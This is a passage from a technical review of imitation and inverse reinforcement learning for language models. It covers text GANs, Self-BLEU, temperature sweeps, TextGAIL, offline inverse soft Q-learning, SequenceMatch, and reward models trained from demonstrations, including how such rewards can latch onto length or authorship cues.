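Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve both sparse rewards and mode collapse. They replaced the critic with the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, which treats real text as samples from $\exp(R)/Z$, and made $R$ a sum of rewards for individual tokens. They updated the reward as in other maximum-entropy IRL, but weighted each generated sample by $\exp(R)/\pi$ because the policy was not yet optimal. The policy maximised the reward plus its own entropy, which for sequences of equal length is equivalent to KL-regularised RL with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference model. This KL penalty keeps the policy varied, but doesn't keep its text fluent as a pretrained reference model would. Shi and colleagues still needed likelihood pretraining, and got the best results with about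 ten reward updates for each policy update.

One argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that it avoids collapse because $\exp(R)$ is never zero. This is unconvincing, since $\exp(R)$ can be arbitrarily small and the policy still minimises a reverse KL divergence. The entropy term better explains any gain in variety, though the paper making this argument didn't test that term separately.

The IRL model of Shi and colleagues had an oracle score of 6.91, compared with 7.04 for LeakGAN, the best earlier GAN, and 5.75 for the oracle's own sequences. On image captions, they used BLEU-5, which measures how many of a text's word sequences, up to five words long, also occur in a set of reference texts. They scored generated captions against real ones (forward BLEU) and real captions against generated ones (backward BLEU), which reveals kinds of caption the model never writes. The IRL model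 scored 0.54 forward and 0.61 backward, close to the 0.56 and 0.60 of real captions. LeakGAN scored 0.63 forward, higher than real captions, and Shi and colleagues suspected that it was repeating safe phrases.

### Self-BLEU

Most earlier papers had reported only the forward score. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a generator can get a perfect forward BLEU by repeating a single sentence from the corpus. The oracle score has the same flaw, because a model can do well by repeating one highly probable sequence.

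Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, introduced Self-BLEU to detect this. It scores every generated text against all the others in the generated set $S$ and takes the average:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}\big(s,\,S\setminus\{s\}\big).$$

A high Self-BLEU means that a model's texts repeat each other. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on captions, LeakGAN had a higher BLEU-5 than the maximum-likelihood model (0.23 to 0.19), but also a higher Self-BLEU-5 (0.78 to 0.41). LeakGAN would therefore have looked better on BLEU alone, even though its texts were more repetitive.

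Each text in a larger set has more chances to match another, so Self-BLEU scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable, and the computation grows with the square of the set's size, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes. A lower score isn't always better, since random words hardly repeat. The support company should compare its policy's Self-BLEU with that of its staff's replies to the same questions, because the staff will also repeat standard phrases for good reason.

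Even together, BLEU-5 and Self-BLEU-5 only measure short phrases. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. It scored 20.7 out of 100 on BLEU-5 and 19.7 on Self-BLEU-5, almost the same as the training data's 20.7 on both, although its sentences made little sense.

### The temperature sweep

With two scores per model, there is often no clear winner. Caccia and colleagues give these figures for sentences from news articles:

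| | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both quality and variety, but SeqGAN's sentences are worse and more varied than the likelihood model's. To resolve such cases, Caccia and colleagues stopped comparing single points, because any of these models can trade variety for quality without further training. To make this trade, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lower temperatures give safer and more repetitive text.

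A temperature sweep samples from each model at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity, giving one curve per model. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model produces better text at any level of diversity. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the user wants. If training only moves a model along its old curve, changing the sampling temperature would have had the same effect.

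On the oracle benchmark, the likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1.0, worse than every GAN. At 0.4 it scored 5.50, better than all the GANs and Shi and colleagues' IRL model. The oracle's own sequences scored only 5.75, which shows that the score had stopped measuring resemblance to the data. At 0.001 the likelihood model's score improved to 4.58, but the model was producing the same sequence over and over.

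The full curves also measured diversity, and the likelihood model was ahead of the RL-trained GANs throughout. On news text, this held both for BLEU against Self-BLEU and for two language-model scores that depend less on short phrases. The first uses a model trained on real text to score generated text, and the second uses a model trained on generated text to score real text. Caccia and colleagues combined the best techniques from earlier papers into one GAN and ran 300 hyperparameter trials for each dataset, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The best GANs had long pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so they had probably moved little from the likelihood solution. Cooperative training, which doesn't use RL, matched the likelihood model on synthetic data but did worse on news text.

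Two other 2018 papers reached similar conclusions. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* reports that adversarial training consistently hurt performance in hyperparameter searches. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues estimated the probabilities that GANs assign to text and found that the GANs performed substantially worse than the best language models of the time.

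Caccia and colleagues inferred that training only on the expert's text, the problem GANs were meant to fix, did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. That inference is reasonable for news sentences of at most 50 tokens, but it may not hold for long replies or conversations. Their quality measure was also crude. When the likelihood model's BLEU matched that of real text, its sentences were incoherent, and they were consistently good only when its BLEU-5 was about twice that of real text.

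The temperature sweep is still a useful test for any inferred reward. If the support company's new policy beats its SFT model at a single temperature, the reward may only have made the policy more conservative. Sampling the SFT model at several lower temperatures is an easy way to check.

### ScratchGAN

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built the strongest counterexample, ScratchGAN, which was trained without any likelihood pretraining. Its critic scored every prefix of a sentence, so each token got its own reward, $2D-1$, which stays between −1 and 1. They used batches of 512 or more to average out noise, which helped most, and regularised the critic to keep it from memorising the training data. With the best settings for news text, each token's credit included only 23% of the next token's reward and 5% of the one after, so the policy was trained mostly for immediate reward.

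ScratchGAN trained from 50 random seeds without diverging or collapsing once, though *Neural Language Generation*, a 2020 survey, still described text GANs as unstable and extremely sensitive to random initialisation. ScratchGAN was much less successful against likelihood training. It did slightly better on Fréchet distance, which compares the overall distributions of real and generated sentences after another network converts them to vectors. But its perplexity on news text was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model, meaning that ScratchGAN was about as uncertain of each word as if it were choosing evenly among 154. Perplexity favours a model trained to minimise it, so some gap was inevitable. The Fréchet comparison favoured ScratchGAN, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used that measure to choose its best version but used perplexity to choose the likelihood model. ScratchGAN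 also used word vectors pretrained on other text, so it wasn't trained entirely from scratch.

### What pretraining changed

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) tried adversarial training again with pretrained models of about 120 million parameters each, using GPT-2 as the policy and RoBERTa as the critic. After a short warm-up by maximum likelihood, they trained the policy with PPO. The critic compared a human text with a generated text for the same prompt and assigned them probabilities that summed to one, with the higher probability going to the text it rated more human. The generated text's probability was its reward. At first, 30% of the policy's training texts were human-written and had a fixed high reward, which is close to mixing in supervised fine-tuning.

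The main comparison was with GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood. For each task, Wu and colleagues collected 500 human judgements.

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred likelihood | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

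The difference is significant only on the two tasks with prompts, which are the ones that resemble a support desk. These judgements used one sampler setting per task, but Wu and colleagues also ran temperature sweeps with automatic scores, in which TextGAIL did better on every task except news sentences. TextGAIL took about 4.5 times as long to train.

The TextGAIL paper tested what its gain depended on by removing one component at a time on the three-word task. SeqGAN diverged even with pretrained models, so pretraining alone didn't fix the older algorithm. TextGAIL also broke down without PPO or without the human texts. Replacing the paired critic with one that scored each text alone lowered BLEU-2 from 16.2 to 13.7. Starting the critic from random weights lowered it to 15.1, slightly below the maximum-likelihood model's 15.7. On BLEU-2, comparing texts mattered more than pretraining the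 critic, but TextGAIL needed both to beat maximum likelihood.

A separate test, picking the sensible ending to a story, gives more direct evidence that pretraining made the critic better at judging text. The critic that started from RoBERTa was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 51.2%, about chance, for one that started from random weights. Fine-tuned GPT-2, choosing whichever ending it gave the higher probability, was right 69.6% of the time. The pretrained critic's higher accuracy than GPT-2's fits the idea that judging is easier than writing, but RoBERTa and GPT-2 are different pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

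Wu and colleagues attribute TextGAIL's less repetitive output to the policy training on its own text. They didn't test this, and their likelihood model differs from TextGAIL in too many other ways for the comparison to show it. They also never ran TextGAIL with an unpretrained policy. A policy that already writes fluently plausibly gets more informative rewards and is harder for the critic to reject. SeqGAN's trouble after short pretraining suggests this, but the TextGAIL experiments only establish the benefit of pretraining the critic. Wulfmeier and colleagues later applied adversarial imitation to the larger T5 and PaLM 2 models, and work in 2025 and 2026 added more methods for stabilising training.

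The policy didn't match human writing either. Wu and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa classifier to separate the policy's output from human text, and the classifier was right 77% of the time, compared with 94% for the likelihood model's output. A perfect imitation would have reduced accuracy to 50%. The drop to 77% may also overstate the improvement, because TextGAIL had trained against a critic built from the same RoBERTa model and could have learned to avoid only the signs that RoBERTa detects.

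## Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset with a temporal-difference penalty

To train against a critic, the support company has to keep sampling replies and keep a second model in balance with the policy. In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a form of IRL that requires neither. It trains one network on the 5,000 saved replies, as SFT does, and adds one term to the loss. The method is a version of inverse soft Q-learning, which Garg and colleagues introduced for control tasks in 2021. A Q-function estimates the total reward that will follow an action taken in a given state. "Soft" means that this total includes a bonus for entropy, which favors more varied policies.

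### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts with a policy and a critic, then eliminates both the critic and the need to sample from the policy. Let $s$ be a question plus the reply so far, and $a$ the next token. Write $\mu_E(s,a)$ for how often the staff reach $s$ and then write $a$, and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ for how often the policy does. Both count later tokens for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The $\chi^2$ divergence between them is the staff's average of $(\mu_\pi/\mu_E-1)^2$. Nobody has a formula for $\mu_E$, but the divergence also equals the best score any reward can achieve at telling the two apart:

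$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[r-\tfrac14 r^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r].$$

A good reward here is high on the staff's tokens and low on the policy's, and the squared term stops it from growing without limit. The policy tries to minimise this score minus $\lambda$ times its own entropy. Because the combined problem has a saddle point, it has the same solution if we choose the reward first and let the policy respond to it. The policy's response is then ordinary RL with an entropy bonus, for which the solution is known. If $V(s)$ is the most reward and entropy bonus obtainable from $s$ onwards, and $s'$ is the partial reply after adding $a$, then the optimal policy satisfies

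$$r(s,a)=V(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s').$$

The reward therefore follows from the policy and its values, and no separate reward network is necessary.

We still need to remove the policy's samples from the objective. The policy's best achievable total depends only on $V$ at the question. If we discount the differences $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ along a reply and add them up, the later values cancel and only the value at the question remains. This is true of any reply to that question, so we can add up the differences along the staff's replies instead of the policy's. By the formula above, each difference equals $r-\lambda\log\pi$. Subtracting that from $r-\frac14r^2$ leaves $\lambda\log\pi-\frac14r^2$ to maximise over the staff's tokens.

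Finally, set $v=V/\lambda$, divide by $\lambda$, absorb the factor of one quarter into $\lambda$, and change the sign to get a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{staff}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the SFT loss, so setting $\lambda=0$ recovers SFT. IRL adds only the squared term. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) likewise proves that, for $\gamma=1$, inverse soft Q-learning without the squared penalty has the same objective as SFT.

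### What the penalty does

The value $v$ needs no extra network either. At each position a language model gives every token a raw score, or logit, $q(s,a)$, and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The logarithm of the rescaling factor serves as the value:

$$v(s)=\log\sum_a\exp q(s,a),\qquad \log\pi(a\mid s)=q(s,a)-v(s).$$

The first two terms inside the square therefore add up to $q(s,a)$, and the penalty is $\lambda\,(q(s,a)-\gamma v(s'))^2$. In RL, a temporal difference is the gap between an estimate at one step and the estimate a step later. Here it is the gap between the logit of the staff's token and the discounted value at the next position. Wulfmeier and colleagues set the next value to zero after the last token.

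Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the staff's next token is the first, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The logits at the following position are 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which gives a value of 1.87. The second column of figures shows the effect of adding 3 to every logit at the current position.

| | Original logits | Logits raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at this position | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
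| Value at this position | 2.41 | 5.41 |
| Probability of the staff's token | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SFT loss | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Temporal difference | 2 − 0.9 × 1.87 = 0.32 | 5 − 0.9 × 1.87 = 3.32 |
| Penalty | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| Total loss | 0.46 | 5.9 |

Raising all the logits by the same amount changes no probability, so it doesn't affect the SFT loss. It does affect the temporal-difference penalty, which trains the overall level of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

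The temporal difference is also the reward that the model implies for the staff's token, divided by $\lambda$. Minimising the loss therefore makes the staff's tokens likely while keeping their implied rewards as small as possible. If the penalty fell to zero along a whole reply, each value would equal the discounted sum of $-\log\pi$ over the tokens still to come. The logits at each position would then contain information about how predictable the rest of the reply is, which SFT doesn't train them to do.

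The support company's dataset has a single reply to each question. With such data, a network that could set the level of its logits freely at every position could bring the penalty to zero without changing any probability, and would end up with the same policy as SFT. Real networks compute the levels and the probabilities from the same parameters, so training one affects the other. Any advantage over SFT has to come from that interaction, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the interaction will help.

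### Results from 2024

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the loss on two model families that are now obsolete: T5, at 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and PaLM 2, in a small version called Gecko. They trained T5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They trained Gecko on GSM8K, on TLDR, a set of forum posts with summaries, and on 285 million examples of English-to-German translation from WMT22. Every IRL run began with a short period of plain SFT.

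For T5, they plotted accuracy or overlap with reference summaries against Self-BLEU, which measures repetition across a model's outputs. Compared with SFT, the penalty improved task performance slightly and diversity more. The gains in accuracy were clearest on GSM8K, which they suggest may be because the solutions share a structure that IRL can exploit. They also tried the obvious low-compute alternative of adding a bonus to SFT for the entropy of each token's distribution. This gave a worse trade-off between task performance and diversity, and at a strength of 0.1 it ruined the summaries of the larger SFT models.

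Wulfmeier and colleagues ran temperature sweeps for Gecko. On all three tasks, the penalised model scored higher at low temperatures than SFT did at any temperature, though SFT still formed part of the frontier at lower levels of accuracy. Gecko's translations scored 32.3 BLEU on the test set without the penalty and between 33.7 and 35.7 with $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1. SFT was overfitting on the translation task, and the researchers had already stopped its training early to limit this.

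Oddly, a weight of 0.05 worked about as well as one ten times larger. This suggests that $\lambda$ doesn't need careful tuning, but it may also mean that almost any restraint on the logits would have helped. The comparisons include the entropy bonus but not a plain penalty on the size of the logits. Testing that penalty would show whether the link between successive tokens, which is the part that comes from IRL, matters.

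The results on small datasets are the most relevant to a company with 5,000 replies. When Wulfmeier and colleagues cut XSUM to small subsets, SFT's summaries got better and then worse with more training, while the penalised model's didn't decline. The entropy bonus didn't prevent the decline. IRL's gains were larger with smaller datasets and with longer target texts, and Wulfmeier and colleagues connect this to compounding errors. Overfitting seems at least as good an explanation for the effect of dataset size. A company can guard against overfitting without the penalty by holding back some replies and keeping the version of the model that does best on them, so it should compare the penalised model with an SFT model chosen this way.

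### What it costs

Wulfmeier and colleagues timed one update of each method in milliseconds. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is the critic-based method that TextGAIL adapted to text.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Offline IRL update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling a batch, if on-policy | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

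The penalty adds 4% to the time of an SFT update on the smallest model. It adds 44% and 31% on the larger two, though the SFT runs used smaller batches, which exaggerates the difference. GAIL has to sample as well as update, so it takes about 894 milliseconds on T5-base, nearly five times as long as SFT. These figures depend on the hardware and the code, but sampling is slow on any hardware because the model generates tokens one at a time.

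### The reward it recovers

After training, the company can compute a reward for any token from the logits, as $q(s,a)-\gamma v(s')$, and sum these rewards to score a reply. To check whether such scores agree with the usual measures of quality, Wulfmeier and colleagues had the models respond to all the validation prompts, then calculated the rank correlation between the summed rewards and each task's metric. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the responses by summed reward gives the same order as ranking them by the metric.

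| Task and metric | IRL reward | Same formula after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.17 | −0.02 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count the single words and word pairs that a summary shares with a reference. On translation, the correlation rose with $\lambda$, which is evidence that the reward's information about quality comes from the penalty. The correlation on GSM8K is too low to help much in picking the correct solution out of several. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the metric, which depends only on the final number, although the steps make up most of the text.

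All of these rewards came from models that also trained on some of their own text, in a 10% proportion, rather than from the purely offline method. Wulfmeier and colleagues found this important for consistent correlations, probably because offline training sets the level of the logits only for partial replies in the dataset, whereas the rewards were tested on text that the model wrote. A company that wants a reward for ranking drafts therefore loses part of the method's cost advantage.

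The comparison with SFT is also less impressive than it looks, because SFT never trains the level of the logits, so applying this formula to them should produce noise. The SFT model's log-probability for the whole response would have been a fairer baseline. Response length might also explain some of the correlation on summaries, since summed rewards and overlap scores can both change with length.

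### Why GAIL was unstable

GAIL has a problem with language models that rarely arises in robotics, because the model's own output determines when a reply ends. If the critic's reward averages −0.1 per token, a 200-token reply scores −20 and an empty one scores about zero, so the policy learns to stop immediately. If the reward averages +0.1, the longest reply allowed scores highest. Wulfmeier and colleagues used positive rewards, and on XSUM the policy often generated text up to the maximum length while its ROUGE-1 score dropped.

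They reduced the problem by adding the SFT loss and a KL penalty to GAIL's loss. The SFT loss considerably improved results on XSUM but wasn't needed on GSM8K. Like SeqGAN's generator, T5 needed likelihood training first, so that the critic couldn't easily reject its text. They still found GAIL very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. The offline loss avoids the problem because it never scores a reply that the policy chose to end.

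### Adding the policy's own text

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried an on-policy version of their loss, which applies the squared penalty to a mixture of the staff's tokens and tokens generated by the policy, but the likelihood term only to the staff's. On GSM8K with T5-base, this made the model's outputs considerably more varied but hardly more accurate. On translation, the best validation score rose from 29.2 BLEU with no sampled text to 29.4 with 10% sampled text and 29.5 with 20%.

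One proposed explanation for the small gains in accuracy comes from a toy problem in which an agent has to cross a row of states to reach a goal, and takes a wrong action by accident 10% of the time. The demonstrations contained no mistakes and so no corrections. When the agent could return to the row after an accident, on-policy training beat offline training by more than 11% in success rate. When it couldn't return, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. A model that can only append tokens is in the second situation because it can't return to the exact text it had before an error. However, it can correct the error in a later sentence, which the toy problem leaves out.

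Wulfmeier and colleagues don't explain why diversity rose so much more, but the form of the loss suggests a reason. Sampled tokens enter the loss only through the squared term, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This term pushes the reward of the policy's own text towards zero, and once that reward is near zero, the policy can improve its objective only by keeping its entropy high. The extra variety may help a company that generates several drafts and chooses among them. Nobody had yet shown that the variety improves later RL on human preferences, which Wulfmeier and colleagues list as an open question.

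### SequenceMatch and the backspace token

If a language model gains little from practice because it can't undo mistakes, developers can give it a way to undo them. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already applied inverse soft Q-learning to text and added a backspace token, which deletes the previous token. A support bot that starts to write the wrong software version could then delete it before the customer sees the reply.

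The staff's finished replies contain no backspaces, so the model has to learn from other data when to use one. Cundy and Ermon occasionally inserted a random token into the training text and followed it with a backspace. They also had the model generate text during training and calculated part of the loss on it. To save time, they kept the last 1,000 generated sequences and used each about eight times. Their final loss still gave SFT a weight of 20%.

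Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first test used 5,000 questions on addition and subtraction in different number bases. SequenceMatch reached 85 to 90% accuracy with the $\chi^2$ divergence, ahead of SFT both with and without inserted errors. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL uses, it reached only 60%, and training was less stable. When they started the model off with wrong digits, it deleted them in all four examples they printed, though it didn't always get the right answer afterwards.

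Inserting plausible wrong digits also improved an SFT model that could use the backspace, while inserting random tokens helped only SequenceMatch. On multiplication, where the errors were also plausible digits, SequenceMatch raised accuracy from 49% to 56%, while SFT with backspaces reached 50%. For a support desk, plausible errors such as the name of a similar product would be more useful than random words, but someone has to design them for each kind of mistake.

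Cundy and Ermon also trained on general web text and measured MAUVE, which compares the distribution of a model's text with that of human text on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| SFT with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| SFT with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

Adding the backspace without changing the loss did not help here. Most of SequenceMatch's advantage over SFT could come from avoiding repetition, since a penalty aimed only at repetition scored nearly as well, and the gap of 0.02 is no larger than the reported error. As in the ScratchGAN comparison, likelihood training has the best perplexity.

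Sampling made each SequenceMatch training step take about five times as long as an SFT step on texts of 1,024 tokens, but less than twice as long on short arithmetic answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues' offline loss is faster but, unlike SequenceMatch, can't teach a model to recover from mistakes. Neither group ran both methods on the same model and task.

### Later use

A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that applied Wulfmeier and colleagues' loss to a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work, *Language Model Distillation* (Yu, Li and Zhang, 2025), has a different purpose. It used offline inverse soft Q-learning to train small language models to imitate larger ones. Yu, Li and Zhang could see the probability the larger model gave to every token, so they restricted training at each position to its most likely tokens. In most runs, these were the tokens that together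 made up 80% of the probability.

Their newest models were from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. They trained a student with 0.5 billion parameters to follow instructions, using a teacher with 3 billion. The student scored 27.8 on ROUGE-L on a held-out test set, compared with 28.8 for the teacher and 24.7 for a student trained by SFT on the teacher's text. Removing the squared penalty lowered the score only to 27.4, and the effect was about as small on two other test sets. Removing the restriction to likely tokens lowered it to 26.6. The support company couldn't use that restriction, because its staff's replies record only the chosen words, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

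## Training a separate reward model from demonstrations alone

Wulfmeier and colleagues' offline loss keeps its reward in the policy's own logits. The support company could instead train a second network that reads a question and a reply and returns a score. Reward models in RLHF work this way, but they learn from preference pairs, which the company doesn't have. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect the demonstrations.
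2. Have a language model answer the same questions, so that each staff reply $y$ has a counterpart $y'$.
3. Assume that the staff reply is better, and fit the reward by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$.
4. Use the reward to pick the best of $N$ drafts (best-of-$N$ selection), or train the policy on it with RL.

Nobody checks whether each staff reply is better than the other reply in its pair. Researchers call these other replies negatives, and their source largely determines what the reward measures.

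### The choice of negatives

This reward, like an ideal critic's, approaches the log-ratio of a reply's probabilities under the two sources. Here $p_E$ denotes the staff's distribution over replies, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the model after SFT.

| Positives | Negatives | Ideal reward | What it can pick up besides quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Starting model | $\log(p_E/\pi_0)$ | Any habit of the staff |
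| Staff | SFT model | $\log(p_E/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ | Habits that SFT failed to copy |
| Staff | Current policy | $\log(p_E/\pi)$, changing as $\pi$ trains | Habits the policy hasn't copied yet |
| Staff | Corrupted staff replies | $\log(p_E/p_{\text{corrupt}})$ | Traces of the corruption |
| SFT model | Starting model | $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$ | Habits that SFT did copy |

Suppose every staff reply ends with the writer's initials and the starting model's replies never do. The initials alone are then enough to separate every pair. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has size 0.5 when the gap is zero, but only 0.007 when the gap is 5. Once the initials produce a large gap, the reward model gets almost no further training on whether the suggested fix is correct. This is the authorship shortcut, in which the reward depends on who wrote a reply instead of how good the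 reply is.

Sampling the negatives from the SFT model removes the most obvious giveaways, since SFT will have taught the model to add initials. It also removes the most obvious differences in quality. The remaining differences are a mixture of real mistakes, such as a wrong fix, and small signs that a network wrote the text.

Taking negatives from the current policy means generating new ones as training goes on. If the reward favours initials, the policy learns to write them, and the next version of the reward has to be based on another difference. Alternating between reward and policy training can therefore remove shortcuts that the policy is able to copy, but not those it never learns.

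Comparing demonstrations with corrupted copies keeps the author the same on both sides. To make the copies, the company could swap a product name in a staff reply or delete a step from the instructions. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* that robotics researchers had already used added noise to rank demonstrations without human help. A reward trained this way may detect only the kinds of damage the company thought of. A limited search found no test of the idea on language models. R-AIRL, a method for scoring reasoning steps, has its own remedy for the shortcut.

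### A reward that measures only length

Suppose the company fits a reward to four pairs of replies. Both replies in each pair give the correct fix, and the only consistent difference is that the staff's reply is longer. The reward is a weight $w$ times the number of words. The average loss is 0.044 at $w=0.05$ and 0.003 at $w=0.1$. It keeps falling as $w$ grows, so the company stops training at $w=0.05$.

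For the check, the company collects four new pairs of nearly equal length in which the model's reply gives the wrong fix.

| Pair | Staff reply (words) | Model reply (words) | Reward gap | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 140 | 80 | 3.0 | Staff |
| Training 2 | 160 | 90 | 3.5 | Staff |
| Training 3 | 120 | 70 | 2.5 | Staff |
| Training 4 | 180 | 100 | 4.0 | Staff |
| Matched 1 | 120 | 118 | 0.10 | Staff |
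| Matched 2 | 140 | 143 | −0.15 | Model |
| Matched 3 | 100 | 102 | −0.10 | Model |
| Matched 4 | 160 | 156 | 0.20 | Staff |

The reward ranks every training pair correctly and would do the same on held-out pairs of the same kind, so an ordinary validation set wouldn't reveal the problem. On the matched pairs, its accuracy is no better than chance. Best-of-$N$ selection with this reward would pick the longest draft. Under KL-regularised RL with $\beta=1$, every extra 100 words would multiply a reply's probability by about 150 relative to the reference model.

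A real check needs hundreds of pairs, which the company can get by sampling many model replies to each question and keeping the one closest in length to the staff's reply. Someone who knows the product must then confirm which reply in each pair is better, because accuracy near 50% could also mean that replies of equal length are equally good. Passing the check rules out only length, so the company should repeat it for initials, formatting and any other habit it can identify.

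### Contrasting two versions of one model

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) deals with the shortcut by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. It runs SFT on the demonstrations, then trains the reward model to prefer the SFT model's replies to the starting model's. Both sets of replies come from versions of one network, so the reward model can't rely on signs that a human or a stronger model wrote a reply.

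This removes only the habits that SFT couldn't copy. If SFT taught the model to write longer replies with initials at the end, the reward can still learn to favour length and initials. The reward also can't learn about any quality that SFT failed to pass on.

The ideal reward is $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, which the company could calculate from the two models without training a third. Optimising it from the starting model with $\beta=1$ only gives back the SFT model. To improve on the SFT model, the company has to move the policy further in the same direction. With the SFT model as the reference and $\beta=1$, for example, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}^2/\pi_0$. If SFT's only effect is to raise the share of replies naming the software version from 30% to 80%, this policy names it in 97%. It would also exaggerate any bad habit that SFT made more common.

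Sun and van der Schaar tested the method on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, with GPT-4 writing the demonstrations. They obtained 42,700 demonstrations for the helpful task and 25,600 for the harmless task, where the provider's content filter blocked many requests. They used GPT-2 for the harmless task and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for the helpful task. They scored the results with public reward models and also had GPT-4 compare replies directly.

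They trained one reward on each of three contrasts: SFT model against starting model, demonstrations against starting model, and demonstrations against SFT model. When each reward chose among drafts from the SFT model, the contrast between the two versions of the model gave the highest scores and win rates. This is the most direct evidence available that the choice of negatives matters. GPT-4 then compared the drafts this reward chose with ordinary output from the SFT model:

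| | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the chosen draft | 67.7% | 93.2% |
| Tie | 14.7% | 3.9% |
| Preferred the SFT output | 17.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, so as a judge it may favour replies that resemble its own. The chosen drafts also benefited from extra sampling. A fairer baseline would choose among the same drafts with a simpler score, such as the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

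On the harmless task, a public reward model scored GPT-4's demonstrations at 1.70, the SFT version of GPT-2 at 1.79, the best of 10 drafts at 2.17 and the best of 50 drafts at 2.33. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as performance beyond the demonstrator's. But GPT-2 is far weaker than GPT-4, and it outscored GPT-4 even with SFT alone, so the score must reflect something much narrower than overall quality. GPT-4 also declined to answer some of the test questions, which may have affected its score.

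### Alternating between reward and policy

Li and colleagues use a two-level objective that fits the reward so that its optimal policy makes the demonstrations likely. This objective requires negative examples sampled from the current policy. Their explicit algorithm, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), repeats the usual loop of sampling, reward updates and policy training for $T$ rounds, with $K$ reward updates in each. Training takes about twice as long as SFT, plus the time to generate replies.

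In their experiments with RFT, Li and colleagues set $T$ to one. They trained the reward model to completion and then the policy, so the negatives came only from the starting model. The starting model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, already fine-tuned on the 160,000 preferred replies in Anthropic's data. For demonstrations, they used the 10,000 replies that a public reward model scored highest. RFT outperformed further SFT on the same replies.

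However, the outcome was scored by the same public reward model, which is meant to predict human preferences. The result suggests that a learned reward can get more out of well-chosen replies than SFT does, but the way Li and colleagues selected the demonstrations had already put preference information into them.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternated between RL and reward training, generating new negatives from the updated policy after each round of RL and then training the reward again. They also bounded the gap between the likelihood objective and its estimate from a finite set of demonstrations. For 5,000 demonstrations, rewards between 0 and 10 and log-probabilities no lower than −200, the bound is about 4 with 95% confidence. This doesn't rule out overfitting, because the bound holds for a reward chosen in advance, whereas training chooses the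 reward using the demonstrations.

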